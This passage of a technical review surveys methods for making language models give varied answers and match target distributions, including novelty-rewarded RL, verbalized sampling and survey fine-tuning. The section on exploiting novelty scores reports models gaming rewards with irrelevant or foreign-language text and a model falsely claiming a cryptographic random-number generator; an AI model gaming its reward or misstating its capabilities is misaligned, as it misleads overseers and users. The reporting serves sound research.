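Suppose a group contains Cairo three times and Moroni once, and the similarity is 1 for identical answers and 0 for different ones. $D$ is −0.38 for all four answers, −0.69 without Moroni, and −0.27 without one of the Cairos. Moroni therefore gets a novelty credit of +0.31, and each Cairo gets −0.11. If all four answers are correct, GRPO gives them scores of zero, so only the novelty credit affects the model, and it pushes the model toward Moroni. If all the answers in a group are wrong, the credit likewise acts alone and pushes the model toward the most unusual mistake.

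Li and colleagues found that adding SetPO to GRPO raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average pass@1 on six math benchmarks from 47.2% to 52.8%. SetPO also improved two stronger variants of GRPO, by 2.7 and 2.1 points. With a 32-billion-parameter model, pass@1 on two sets of hard competition problems rose by almost five points.

The test most relevant to variety was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Many puzzles have several solutions. With seven answers per prompt in training, the GRPO model found at least two different correct solutions to 351 puzzles, and the SetPO model did so for 415. On those puzzles, the GRPO model found an average of 2.3 different solutions and the SetPO model found 3.5. SetPO's lead in pass@k also widened as $k$ increased to 64. Li and colleagues did not measure how often each solution appeared.

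### Multiplying quality by novelty

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DARLING, which multiplies each answer's quality score by the share of the seven other answers in its group that differ from it in meaning. Unlike Poly-EPO, it scores each answer separately, so a wrong answer to a math problem gets zero however much it differs from the others. Suppose all eight answers are right, with six saying Cairo and two saying Moroni. Each Cairo gets $2/7$ and each Moroni gets $6/7$, which pushes the model toward an even split.

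If the answers differ in quality, the multiplication means that, in a large group, an answer of quality $r_i$ that the model gives with probability $q_i$ earns $r_i(1-q_i)$ on average. Apart from the effect of any KL penalty, training settles when all the answers the model still gives earn the same average reward. This is the condition for maximizing pass@2, with quality in place of the chance of being right. Answers with scores of 10, 6 and 4 would appear 61%, 35% and 3% of the time, and answers with scores of 10, 9 and 8 would appear 40%, 34% and 26% of the time. The frequencies depend on the scale used to score quality, which is unrelated to any population or stated target.

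The team trained a classifier on the human judgments behind NoveltyBench to decide whether two chat replies differ, and it agreed with people on 78% of test pairs. For math, they trained another to imitate Llama-3.3-70B's judgments of whether two solutions use different strategies.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from real conversations. The table gives the number of distinct answers out of ten on NoveltyBench and two measures of quality. Each quality measure is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o judged the model's reply better than another model's.

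| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Distinct answers | AlpacaEval 2 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 5.28 | 31.9% | 7.1% |
| GRPO | 2.08 | 48.7% | 61.1% |
| GRPO without rescaling | 2.28 | 52.6% | 68.1% |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% | 68.8% |

DARLING kept the original model's variety, while GRPO lost more than half of it. DARLING's gain in quality is less impressive than it looks, because DARLING also leaves out a step in which GRPO normally divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. GRPO without this step achieved nearly all of DARLING's gain in creative writing and more than half of its gain on AlpacaEval. On hard math and coding prompts, DARLING won 31.1% of comparisons and GRPO 33.9%, a difference within the margin of error.

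On competition math, Qwen3-4B-Base had an average pass@1 of 23.4% after GRPO and 26.9% after DARLING. Pass@128 rose from 50.2% before training to 53.4% with GRPO and 61.0% with DARLING. With a 14-billion-parameter model, DARLING's lead in pass@128 was ten points. Three of the four test sets have only 30 problems each, so the exact figures are uncertain, but DARLING had the higher pass@128 on every one.

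Li and colleagues attribute the higher pass@1 to exploration. A model that tries more approaches during training is more likely to find one that works, which training can then reinforce. Poly-EPO provides some support for this. For much of training, it found at least one right answer to more of the training problems than GRPO did.

### Choosing rare answers over common ones

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, use quality as a filter instead. Their method, DivPO, draws a pool of answers and scores them with a reward model. It chooses the most unusual answer from those with scores near the top of the range and the least unusual from those near the bottom. Ordinary DPO then trains the model to prefer the first answer to the second, using only this one pair from each pool.

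Lanchantin and colleagues tried three measures of novelty: low probability under the model, rare words, and a judgment by another language model. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct invented people, giving each a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. The original model named more than 10% of them Astrid. Every validly formatted answer counted as equally good, so DivPO only had to prefer rare answers to common ones. The researchers generated 10,000 people with each model and measured the share of unique names, cities and occupations. By this measure, DivPO was up to 30% more diverse than the original model. It was up to 45.6% more diverse than DPO, and its answers were also rated higher in quality than DPO's. In a story-writing task, the researchers report 74.6% more diversity and similar win rates.

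The most common names also became more evenly distributed, but nothing in DivPO makes this levelling stop at the frequencies of real names. If John is more common than Astrid in both the model and the population, DivPO still treats John as the less desirable answer. Its balance of quality and variety depends on the task. In the DARLING experiments, DivPO kept 4.34 distinct answers out of ten, about twice as many as GRPO, but won 43.5% of the AlpacaEval comparisons, five percentage points less than GRPO.

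### How models exploit a novelty score

A model can raise its novelty score through whichever measured differences are easiest to produce. The DARLING team tested this by replacing their classifier with a count of four-word sequences that appear in only one of the answers. In math, the model learned to add irrelevant text. For example, after giving its final answer to a geometry problem, it discussed which parts had been tough and what it had learned. Other answers contained text in a different language. Average pass@1 was 22.5%, slightly below plain GRPO. In chat, this version's rated quality was about the same as DARLING's, but it gave only 3.59 distinct answers out of ten.

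A classifier that compares meanings is harder to exploit, but it can still reward variation that does not change the answer. Li and colleagues print four replies from a DARLING model to a request for a random animal. Two name the quokka, each with different facts about it. The model also gave 53 twice in four tries when asked for a number from 1 to 100, and claimed that its numbers came from a cryptographically strong random-number generator, which it did not have. Li and colleagues regard the new explanations as useful variety. That may be true for shopping advice, where a second reason to buy the same wallet can help. But new facts about quokkas are irrelevant to how often the model names one, and a classifier that counts them as differences weakens the pressure to name another animal.

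The same problem affects the evaluation. DARLING's classifier and NoveltyBench's own classifier were both trained on the NoveltyBench annotations, so a model that exploits a weakness in one may also get undeserved credit from the other. Comparing only the final answers would avoid this for numbers and animals, but not for stories.

Poly-EPO's designers saw the model exploit their judge by guessing the final answer without any reasoning, or by writing unintelligible text. They now instruct the judge to put such replies in a separate group that does not count toward the number of strategies, and not to treat an arithmetic mistake as a new strategy. Orney and colleagues acknowledge that models may find other ways to exploit the judge.

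*SPIRAL* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that uses no novelty score. The model writes several independent solutions, then reads a set of them and writes a final one. Only the final solution is checked for correctness, and each earlier solution gets credit according to how well the sets that contain it turn out. Irrelevant remarks earn credit only if they help the model reach the right answer. With the same amount of training compute, Hamid and colleagues report up to 15% higher performance than GRPO when the model combines its own solutions in this way. A set is useful here if it contains the ideas the final solution needs, so the model doesn't have to produce each idea with any particular frequency.

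## Can a model write out its answers with probabilities instead?

After training on sets of separate replies, a model still has to vary its answers from one request to the next. A model can also write several answers in a single reply, where each answer depends on the earlier ones and is unlikely to repeat them. If the model gives each answer a probability, ordinary software can make the random choice. When a user asks for a random city, the model would supply a list of cities and a frequency for each, which a random-number generator lacks.

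### The prompt and the draw

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues apply this idea with a prompt and no training. The instructions tell the model to sample five possible responses at random from the full distribution and to write each one with a numeric probability. The user's request, such as one for a short story about a bear, follows unchanged.

Suppose a model is asked for an African capital and lists Cairo with probability 0.5, Nairobi with 0.3 and Abuja with 0.2. A program then draws a random number between 0 and 1. It returns Cairo if the number is at most 0.5, Nairobi if it is between 0.5 and 0.8, and Abuja if it is higher. If the listed probabilities don't add up to one, the program first divides each by their total.

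The program has to make this draw. If the model picks from its own list of answers instead, the pick is another model output, so a model that always says Cairo when asked directly may well pick Cairo from every list.

The model still determines which answers are on the list, and repeated calls can return different lists. An answer's real frequency is therefore its average weight across lists:

$$P(y)=\sum_L P(L)\,w_L(y),$$

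where $P(L)$ is the probability that the model writes list $L$, and $w_L(y)$ is the weight of answer $y$ on that list, or zero if it is missing. Here is an example with three possible lists:

| List | How often the model writes it | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | Cairo 0.5, Nairobi 0.3, Abuja 0.2 |
| B | 30% | Cairo 0.4, Accra 0.4, Dakar 0.2 |
| C | 10% | Nairobi 0.5, Moroni 0.3, Accra 0.2 |

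Cairo's frequency is $0.6\cdot0.5+0.3\cdot0.4=0.42$. Nairobi comes to 23%, Accra to 14%, Abuja to 12%, Dakar to 6% and Moroni to 3%. No single list contains these numbers, so a reader can't tell from one reply how often the whole procedure returns each answer.

The weights can also count the same preference twice. Suppose the target is 50/30/20, and the model writes lists of two answers by drawing one in the right proportions and then another from those that remain. Common answers then appear on more lists and also get more weight on each list. Picking from each list by weight gives about 55/29/16, and picking evenly gives 42/34/24. Even accurate probabilities therefore don't guarantee the right frequencies when the lists are short and vary from call to call.

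Zhang and colleagues also tested two extended versions. In *VS-CoT*, the model reasons step by step before writing the list. In *VS-Multi*, it writes five answers and then five more in the same conversation. The prompt can also ask only for answers from the tails of the distribution, each with a probability below a threshold such as 0.10. Five such answers have a total probability below one half, so they can't be a complete distribution. The numbers serve mainly to request unusual answers, and lowering the threshold increased diversity.

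### Is the most typical list a varied one?

The argument for the method starts with a model so collapsed that it always gives the same reply to a given prompt. Such a model always tells the most typical joke when asked for one, but when asked for five it always writes the most typical list of five, which contains five different jokes because lists rarely repeat an item. Picking one of them at random, with equal chances, gives each joke a frequency of 20%. If the model also lists a probability for each answer, drawing by those probabilities can reproduce any distribution over the listed answers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that prompting for a list with probabilities can approximate the distribution the base model learned in its initial training.

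The proof shows that a suitable list could exist. It assumes that the list contains every possible answer and that each written probability equals the base model's probability, so the final frequencies match the base model's. It doesn't explain why the list the model is most likely to write would have those probabilities, and a list of five answers leaves out most of the possibilities. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the written probabilities will contain some error, and show that the error in the final frequencies is no larger.

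If raters prefer familiar text, they presumably prefer familiar lists too, so the list can become stereotyped. A model that always wrote the same five African capitals would have at most five effective choices, so its collision ratio would be at least 10.8 compared with an even choice among 54 capitals. That is much better than the ratio of 54 for a model that always answers Cairo, but it is still severe mode collapse.

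The claim that only probabilities allow uneven frequencies also depends on the list having no repeats. A model asked for ten draws from a bag of marbles can write "red" seven times and "blue" three times. Picking one of the ten with equal probability then gives red 70% of the time and blue 30%.

Zhang and colleagues tested the written probabilities on the 50 American states. They averaged the probabilities that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote in ten trials and compared them with how often each state's name appears in RedPajama, a public collection of training text. The two distributions were fairly close, with a KL divergence of 0.12, though by Pinsker's inequality the total variation could still be up to 0.24. When asked directly for a state, models mostly repeated a few, such as California and Texas. The test covers only one question about very familiar facts, and it doesn't show whether the model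 remembered how often text mentions each state or reasoned that large states must come up more often.

Another test used Tulu 3, a family of models with published copies from each stage of post-training. On poems, the 70-billion-parameter base model had a diversity score of 45.4%. After DPO, the model scored 10.8% with direct requests and around 30% with verbalized sampling. Verbalized sampling recovered much of the lost diversity, but the score was still about a third lower than the base model's.

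### Poems, stories and jokes

For the main experiments on creative writing, Zhang and colleagues took 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes. For each prompt and method they collected 30 texts, either from 30 separate requests or from six requests for five texts each. Diversity is one minus the average similarity between the numerical representations of the texts, in percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded quality out of 100. The table averages the published results for each model, nine for poems and stories and ten for jokes, with diversity first and quality second:

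| Prompt | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One text per request | 11.4 / 61.9 | 22.3 / 59.7 | 30.0 / 84.0 |
| List without probabilities | 18.3 / 61.2 | 29.6 / 56.9 | 57.5 / 83.9 |
| List with probabilities | 21.9 / 61.0 | 34.7 / 56.5 | 62.5 / 82.8 |
| VS-CoT | 25.8 / 64.7 | 38.2 / 57.4 | 62.9 / 83.0 |
| VS-Multi | 23.2 / 66.4 | 36.0 / 59.0 | 62.8 / 81.7 |

Verbalized sampling produced answers that were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct requests. In one example, a model answered five separate requests for a joke about cars with the same pun about a fork in the road, while verbalized sampling produced five different jokes. But asking for a plain list, without probabilities, provided between 59% and 85% of the gain. Quality fell slightly for poems and jokes and by about three points for stories, and VS-Multi avoided most of the loss on stories.

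Adding probabilities made more of a difference in human ratings. Raters compared pairs of texts on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). For stories, direct requests scored 2.74, plain lists 2.76 and verbalized sampling 3.06. For poems, the scores were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. For jokes, they were 1.83, 2.93 and 3.01, so most of the gain came from the plain list. The study had only 30 pairs for each method and type of text and used a single model for each type, so these differences are less certain than the direction of the overall effect.

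In all of these experiments, the researchers used every text on every list rather than drawing texts according to their written probabilities. The results are therefore evidence about how varied the lists were, but not about whether the probabilities were right.

**Model size.** Zhang and colleagues report that larger models gain 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. They compared GPT-4.1 with GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but their detailed results support the claim only for poems. With the standard prompt, the two larger models gained an average of 9.7 points on poems and the two smaller ones 6.3, although GPT-4.1 gained less than GPT-4.1-mini. The smaller models gained slightly more on stories (11.4 points against 10.7) and on jokes. The larger models lost less quality on average in all three tasks, so it is safer to say that capable models handle the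 longer prompt better than to say that they gain more diversity from it.

### Dice, lists of facts and donations

Two further experiments had a target distribution. In one, models simulated 600 rolls of a die. In the other, they answered 40 questions such as *Name a US state*, each with at least 20 correct answers. Each method produced 100 answers per question, with 20 answers per list. The target was how often each answer appears in RedPajama. Coverage is the share of the known correct answers that appeared at least once. All figures are averages over models:

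| Prompt | Die: KL from uniform | Questions: KL from text frequencies | Coverage | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per request | 0.926 | 14.4 | 10% | 100% |
| "Another one" in the same conversation | 0.119 | 5.4 | 51% | 96% |
| List without probabilities | 0.058 | 4.3 | 64% | 96% |
| List with probabilities | 0.027 | 3.5 | 67% | 96% |
| VS-Multi | 0.029 | 3.2 | 71% | 96% |

In the test with questions, Zhang and colleagues counted every listed answer once, regardless of the probability the model had written beside it. They also pooled the generated numbers in the dice test, which favors lists because the models wrote five rolls at a time. If every reply contained five different faces, the KL divergence couldn't exceed 0.18, even if the same face was always missing. A fair die would average about 0.004 in 600 rolls, so verbalized sampling came much closer to a fair die than direct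 requests did, but didn't match it.

The large KL values for the questions mostly reflect missing answers. A model that always named the same state, one with a 5% share, would have a reverse KL of 3.0, well below 14.4. A forward KL that assigns a tiny probability to answers that never appeared would likely produce values that high. It would then depend heavily on coverage, and moving from single answers to a plain list accounts for more than 90% of the improvement in both columns.

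Only one experiment, a simulation of conversations about donating to charity, used the written probabilities to choose the model's answers. In the original conversations, one person tried to persuade another to give part of a small payment to Save the Children. The simulation recreated 200 of these conversations, with a model as the person being persuaded and GPT-4.1 as the persuader. At every turn, the model wrote several possible replies, and the software used their probabilities to choose one.

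The main measure was the *Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic*, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A value of 0.39 means that, for some amount of money, the share of real people who gave that much or less differs by 39 percentage points from the share of simulated people who did.

| Method, average over nine models | Gap in donations |
|---|---|
| One reply per turn | 0.390 |
| List without probabilities | 0.287 |
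| Five replies, drawn by written probability | 0.246 |
| Model decides how many replies, drawn evenly | 0.198 |
| Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on the human replies | 0.119 |

For all nine models, ignoring the probabilities gave a better match than using them. The two versions also differed in who decided the number of replies, so the gap may not be due to the probabilities alone, but the result doesn't suggest that the written numbers are good weights. DeepSeek-R1 with even draws reached 0.114, slightly better than the fine-tuned model. Verbalized sampling made the simulated group more like the real one, but it barely improved predictions of what a particular person would give. The average error for individual conversations was 0.65 with single replies and 0.63 with either version of verbalized sampling.

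### Training data, facts and cost

Varied lists are useful even when exact frequencies don't matter. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each write 1,000 competition math problems using each method, five per request. Qwen3-32B solved the problems, and the researchers fine-tuned three smaller Qwen models on the results. Average accuracy on three math benchmarks was 32.8% before this training. It fell to 30.6% with problems from direct requests, and rose to 34.3% with plain lists, 36.1% with verbalized sampling and 37.5% with VS-Multi.

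Zhang and colleagues tested factual accuracy on 300 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The first or most probable answer was correct 31.0% of the time with direct requests, 32.9% with verbalized sampling and 34.8% with VS-CoT. Step-by-step reasoning without a list reached 34.2%, so most of VS-CoT's small advantage probably came from the reasoning. They also report no loss of safety.

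The factual check shows that asking for a list doesn't make the top answer worse. It doesn't test drawing at random from the list, which would often return a less probable answer. If a model gives the correct date a probability of 0.6 and divides the rest among wrong dates, the top answer is right, but a random draw is wrong 40% of the time. A program that uses verbalized sampling therefore needs a way to identify tasks that call for variety.

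The cost of each useful answer depends on how many answers the user keeps. Zhang and colleagues compared methods at the same total number of responses, which fits someone who needs 1,000 math problems and can keep all five from every request. A user who wants one 300-word story has to pay for about 1,500 words and wait for all of them. Longer lists would reduce the repetition between calls, but the researchers noticed that quality falls when the list is too long.

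### A plain list does about as well

An independent comparison from 2026 found no clear benefit from the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* studies how to choose the most suitable model for a diverse set of answers, and its standard prompt simply asks a model to generate all the answers it can. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) leaves verbalized sampling out of its main experiments because it performed about the same as this prompt or worse. These are the coverage figures for simple questions when models could give up to 100 answers:

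| Prompt | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list, asked for in the user's prompt | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| List with probabilities, in the user's prompt | 93.8% | 87.2% |
| Plain list, asked for in the system prompt | 83.0% | 76.3% |
| List with probabilities, in the system prompt (the original form) | 89.3% | 77.6% |

Moving the instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that comes before the user's request, reduced coverage in every case, by up to 16.5 points. Adding probabilities raised coverage in three of the four comparisons and lowered it in the fourth, with GPT-4o. This agrees with the results of Zhang and colleagues, in which coverage rose only from 64% to 67% when the list included probabilities. Probabilities may still help with frequencies, since coverage doesn't measure how often each answer appears. But someone who only needs many different answers can leave the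 probabilities out.

### Coin flips by rejection

When the target distribution is already known, the model doesn't have to write it out. *Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) adapts *rejection sampling*, a standard way to turn draws from one distribution into draws from another. For example, to get 1 with probability 0.7, a program can flip a fair coin, keep every 1, and keep each 0 with probability 3/7. Out of 14 flips, it keeps seven 1s and three 0s on average, the desired 70/30 split.

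In *verbalized rejection sampling*, a program flips a fair coin and the model decides whether to keep the result. The prompt describes the target distribution, the fair coin and the current flip, and the model reasons briefly before answering "T" or "F". For a 70/30 coin, this takes an average of 1.4 model calls per kept flip.

Xiao and colleagues tested 101 coins, with probabilities from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and collected 100 results for each. When they asked Llama-3.1-70B directly, the frequency of 1s was off by about 0.20, averaged over four ways of describing the coin. Rejection sampling reduced this to 0.06. A perfect sampler would have been off by about 0.03 by chance. The other three models also improved. Asking for longer reasoning before a direct answer did not consistently help, and the best wording of the request differed between models.

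Part of the randomness now comes from outside the model, and some decisions need no randomness. With the 70/30 coin, the model should always accept a 1 but accept only some of the 0s. If it rejects every 0, the output is all 1s, and if it accepts every 0, the output is 50/50. Xiao and colleagues prove that the procedure can reduce bias under mild assumptions, and find that the wording of the prompt contributes some of the gain. A program has to flip the fair coin anyway and could just as easily flip the 70/30 one, so the experiment is more useful as evidence that models can judge a proposed draw better than they can make one.

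### Making truthful probabilities pay

Prompting a model for probabilities can't make them accurate. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write several candidate answers in one reply, with a confidence for each.

Their simpler reward is the number of listed answers that are correct. A reply that lists the same answer twice gets no reward, so the model gains nothing by repeating its most likely answer. When a question has only one correct answer, this amounts to training on pass@k, except that the $k$ attempts share one line of reasoning. The ideal model then lists the $k$ answers most likely to be right, and its replies don't need to vary.

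To train the confidences, they add a *proper scoring rule*. This is a way of scoring stated probabilities against what happens, designed so that stating the true probability gives the best average score. They use the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability $q$ and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Lower scores are better. If the answer is correct with probability $p$, the average score is

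$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

The last term doesn't depend on $q$, and the squared term is zero only at $q=p$. Suppose an answer is right 70% of the time. The table compares the Brier score with the plain difference between $q$ and the outcome, which may seem just as reasonable:

| Stated probability | Average Brier score | Average plain difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
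| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The Brier score is best at 0.7, but the plain difference keeps improving up to 1.0, so training on the plain difference would teach the model to assign a probability of 1.0 to anything more likely than not.

For a list of $K$ answers with confidences $q_i$, the full reward is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} c_i\;-\;\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}(q_i-c_i)^2,$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ is correct and 0 otherwise. In one of their examples, a patient is coughing up blood and has chest pain and a fever. The trained model lists pulmonary embolism with a confidence of 0.45, pneumonia with 0.35 and tuberculosis with 0.20. The dataset accepts the last two but not the first. The squared errors are 0.20, 0.42 and 0.64, with an average of 0.42, so the reward is $2-0.42=1.58$.

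The reward needs both parts. With the Brier score alone, a model could list absurd diagnoses, give each a confidence of zero and get a perfect score. In the combined reward, an answer that is right with probability $p$ and has an honest confidence adds $p-p(1-p)/K$ on average, which always increases with $p$.

The resulting numbers are probabilities of being correct, which can differ from target frequencies. For *Name an African capital*, Cairo and Moroni should both have a confidence of 1, which doesn't determine how often a model should give each. The two are the same if chance determines which answer counts as correct. For example, suppose 70% of a population says yes, and each training example compares the model's list with one randomly chosen person's reply. The model then gets the best Brier score on average by writing 0.7 for yes.

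### What the training achieved

Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on three kinds of task, usually having it give three answers per reply. *DDXPlus* contains descriptions of patients, each with several acceptable diagnoses. *HotPotQA-Modified* has trivia questions with one correct answer each, but the researchers removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer them. *MBPP* has short programming tasks that can be solved by different programs.

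The baseline is the same model trained by ordinary RLVR to give one answer, then sampled three times. The coverage score measures how many of the three answers are correct. The paper defines it as a share, but it exceeds 1 for programming, so scores can be meaningfully compared only within a dataset. Accuracy is measured on the first answer on the list or, for the single-answer model, on one of its three samples.

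| Task and training | Coverage score | Tokens for three answers | Accuracy of one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis: single answer | 0.62 | 1,191 | 50% |
| Diagnosis: single answer, then prompted for a list | 0.67 | 695 | 42% |
| Diagnosis: list | 0.79 | 677 | 42% |
| Diagnosis: list with confidences | 0.77 | 510 | 43% |
| Trivia: single answer | 0.17 | 1,466 | 19% |
| Trivia: single answer, then prompted for a list | 0.23 | 551 | 17% |
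| Trivia: list | 0.27 | 544 | 19% |
| Trivia: list with confidences | 0.27 | 622 | 19% |
| Programming: single answer | 0.98 | 512 | 29% |
| Programming: single answer, then prompted for a list | 0.95 | 695 | 35% |
| Programming: list | 1.35 | 235 | 49% |
| Programming: list with confidences | 1.38 | 251 | 48% |

Training on lists gave the best coverage on all three tasks. Prompting the single-answer model for a list achieved only part of the gain or none. The lists also needed 37% to 57% as many tokens as three separate replies, because separate replies repeat much of their reasoning. This reduction applies when all three answers are wanted. Lists may not be faster, though, because the model has to write the answers in order, while it can generate separate replies at the same time.

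On diagnosis, the accuracy of the first answer fell from 50% to 42% with the simpler reward, and from 55% to 43% when both models also trained on confidences. It did not fall on trivia, and it rose sharply on programming. Puri and colleagues list the lower accuracy on diagnosis as a limitation, and it is a serious one for a doctor who reads only the first diagnosis.

The scoring rule improved the confidences. *Expected calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by stated confidence. For the first diagnosis, it was 0.34 after single-answer RLVR, 0.16 after training on lists, and 0.01 after training on lists with the Brier score. Training on a single answer with a Brier score did nearly as well, at 0.02. For programming, the Brier score reduced the error on the first answer from 0.54 to 0.37, but the model was still badly overconfident.

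On trivia, the error was 0.31 with lists and 0.13 with a single answer, even though both models were trained with a Brier score. The correct answer was among the three candidates less than 30% of the time, so their confidences should usually have added up to much less than one. Instead, the model kept making them add up to one. Training penalized this but never eliminated it, apparently because the model rarely produced anything else. The confidences for the three diagnoses in the example above also add up to exactly one, although several diagnoses can be acceptable at once.

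When a model makes the probabilities in its list add up to one, it leaves none for answers missing from the list, so sampling from the list never produces those answers. A program that rescales accurate confidences to add up to one has the same effect.

### The single answer stays collapsed

Verbalized sampling does not change the model's parameters, so if someone asks the same model directly for a joke about cars, it will tell the one about the fork in the road as often as before. Where the method achieves the right frequencies, they come from combining the prompt, the model and a program that draws an answer. Copies of a model that choose which server to inspect by answering directly do not benefit from the method.

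Training on lists changes the parameters, and some variety between replies can remain. Puri and colleagues compared 30 separate diagnoses from the single-answer model with ten lists of three from the model trained to write lists. Together, the ten lists contained about eight different diagnoses on average, compared with four for the separate replies. But the reward doesn't depend on whether replies differ from each other, so a model could write the same list every time and still get the highest possible reward. If that list started with tuberculosis, a program that reads only the first answer would get tuberculosis every time.

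Developers could move the frequencies into the model itself by drawing answers from the written lists and using them as examples for ordinary SFT. The fine-tuned model could then answer directly, without writing a list first. It would also learn any errors in the lists, including their omissions.

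## Can a model reproduce how opinion is spread in a population?

Developers can take example answers for SFT from model-written lists or from people. Skobelev and colleagues used people's survey answers and came close to the real shares, but only on questions in the training data. A polling researcher who already has those answers has little need for a model, but would like to know the shares for a question nobody has asked yet or a group nobody has surveyed.

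The model receives a question with its answer options and a description of a group, such as people living in the American South, and must estimate the share of the group that would choose each option.

### Three ways to read the shares out of a model

A researcher can look up the probabilities that the model gives to the option letters. This takes little compute, but it works only for models whose probabilities are available. She can also have the model answer many times as a member of the group and count the answers. Or she can ask it to write down the percentages, much as in verbalized sampling, and use them as they are.

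Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, made an early comparison. They used 100 contentious questions from American opinion polls, 100 from international surveys, and a new set of ratings in which 346 people said how likely they were to read various books. In place of separate simulated answers, they had the model write one string of 30 answers. The table gives the average total variation from the real shares:

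| Model | Option probabilities | String of 30 answers | Written percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| Anthropic Opus | not tested | 0.325 | 0.226 |
| Anthropic Haiku | not tested | 0.309 | 0.254 |

The option probabilities, which were concentrated on one or two options, had a larger error than the 0.363 obtained by assuming that every option is equally popular. Adjusting the temperature reduced GPT-4's error to 0.273, but Llama 3's only to 0.469.

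Every model was most accurate when it wrote percentages. Some of the advantage over the strings is sampling noise, since even 30 draws from the true distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average. That noise could explain the small difference for GPT-3.5. The larger differences fit the pattern seen with dice and servers, where models can describe a distribution but not draw from it.

Even the best of these results is modest. On the American polls and the books, the percentages GPT-4 wrote had an error of 0.204, compared with an average of 0.250 for people who guessed the same shares. Meister and colleagues find this discouraging, because people are known to be bad at guessing what their political opponents think, and no one would base social science on such guesses. Every model except GPT-3.5 did better when shown how the group had answered five similar questions.

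Later work tested repeated simulated answers properly. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, had models answer 59 questions about the economy in free text, as if in an interview, and a second model sorted the replies into the four official options. They did this for Americans in general and for six groups, such as Democrats and Protestants, with three base models and their post-trained versions. The figures are again total variation, with the base model first:

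| Model | Written percentages | Simulated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.236 / 0.213 | 0.263 / 0.458 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.278 / 0.285 | 0.248 / 0.372 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.223 / 0.185 | 0.274 / 0.427 |

Base models were much better at simulating answers, and post-trained models were usually better at writing percentages. In the simulations, post-trained models concentrated their answers on too few options, even at a temperature of 1.5. They also made the differences between groups about twice their real size, while base models shrank them to about 70%.

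The base models' simulations were still poor in absolute terms. An even split across the options has an error of 0.271, and the base models beat it in only 11 of 21 comparisons. They beat it in 20 of 21 by Wasserstein distance, so the shares they misplaced tended to go to neighboring options. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an error of 0.142 when it wrote out percentages. Asking a capable assistant for percentages is therefore the better choice when only the shares are needed. A base model makes sense when the replies themselves are needed, for example to populate a simulated town.

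### SubPOP

All of these models had to rely on whatever their training data contained about public opinion. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained models on the task itself. Their dataset, SubPOP, has 3,362 questions. The 3,229 training questions come from 53 rounds of the American Trends Panel, a survey that the Pew Research Center runs about 20 times a year. For each question, the dataset gives the share of people who chose each answer in 22 groups defined by region, education, sex, race, income, party, ideology or religion, which makes about 70,000 pairs of a question and a group. The other 133 questions, used only for testing, come from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs.

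The prompt contains one fact about the group, followed by the question and its lettered options. The loss is the forward KL divergence from the group's distribution over the options to the model's, averaged over questions and groups. The group's distribution serves as a soft target, like those Baldelli and colleagues used for numbers, but no trie is needed because each option is a single letter.

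Suh and colleagues also tried two simpler targets with Llama-2-7B. When they fine-tuned the model on only the most popular answer in each group, the distance between its answer shares and the real ones was 0.163, hardly better than the 0.173 before fine-tuning. When they copied each example 100 times, with the answers in the right proportions, the distance fell to 0.107. Fine-tuning on the full distribution gave 0.106 with a hundredth as many examples.

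The distance here is the Wasserstein distance, which suits ordered options because, unlike KL, it takes their order into account. Training directly on the Wasserstein distance still gave no better results on that measure than training on KL.

All four models were base models. The table compares each model's result after training with its best result from any prompt. The Pew questions come from 14 survey rounds that were not in the training data.

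| Wasserstein distance | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, best prompt | 0.173 | 0.170 | 0.153 | 0.138 |
| Pew, fine-tuned | 0.106 | 0.102 | 0.096 | 0.094 |
| General Social Survey, best prompt | 0.206 | 0.194 | 0.175 | 0.160 |
| General Social Survey, fine-tuned | 0.121 | 0.113 | 0.115 | 0.096 |

Prompting alone gave Llama-2-7B almost no advantage over an even split across the answer options, which scores 0.178 on the Pew questions and 0.208 on those from the other institution's survey. Fine-tuning helped about as much on that survey as on Pew's.

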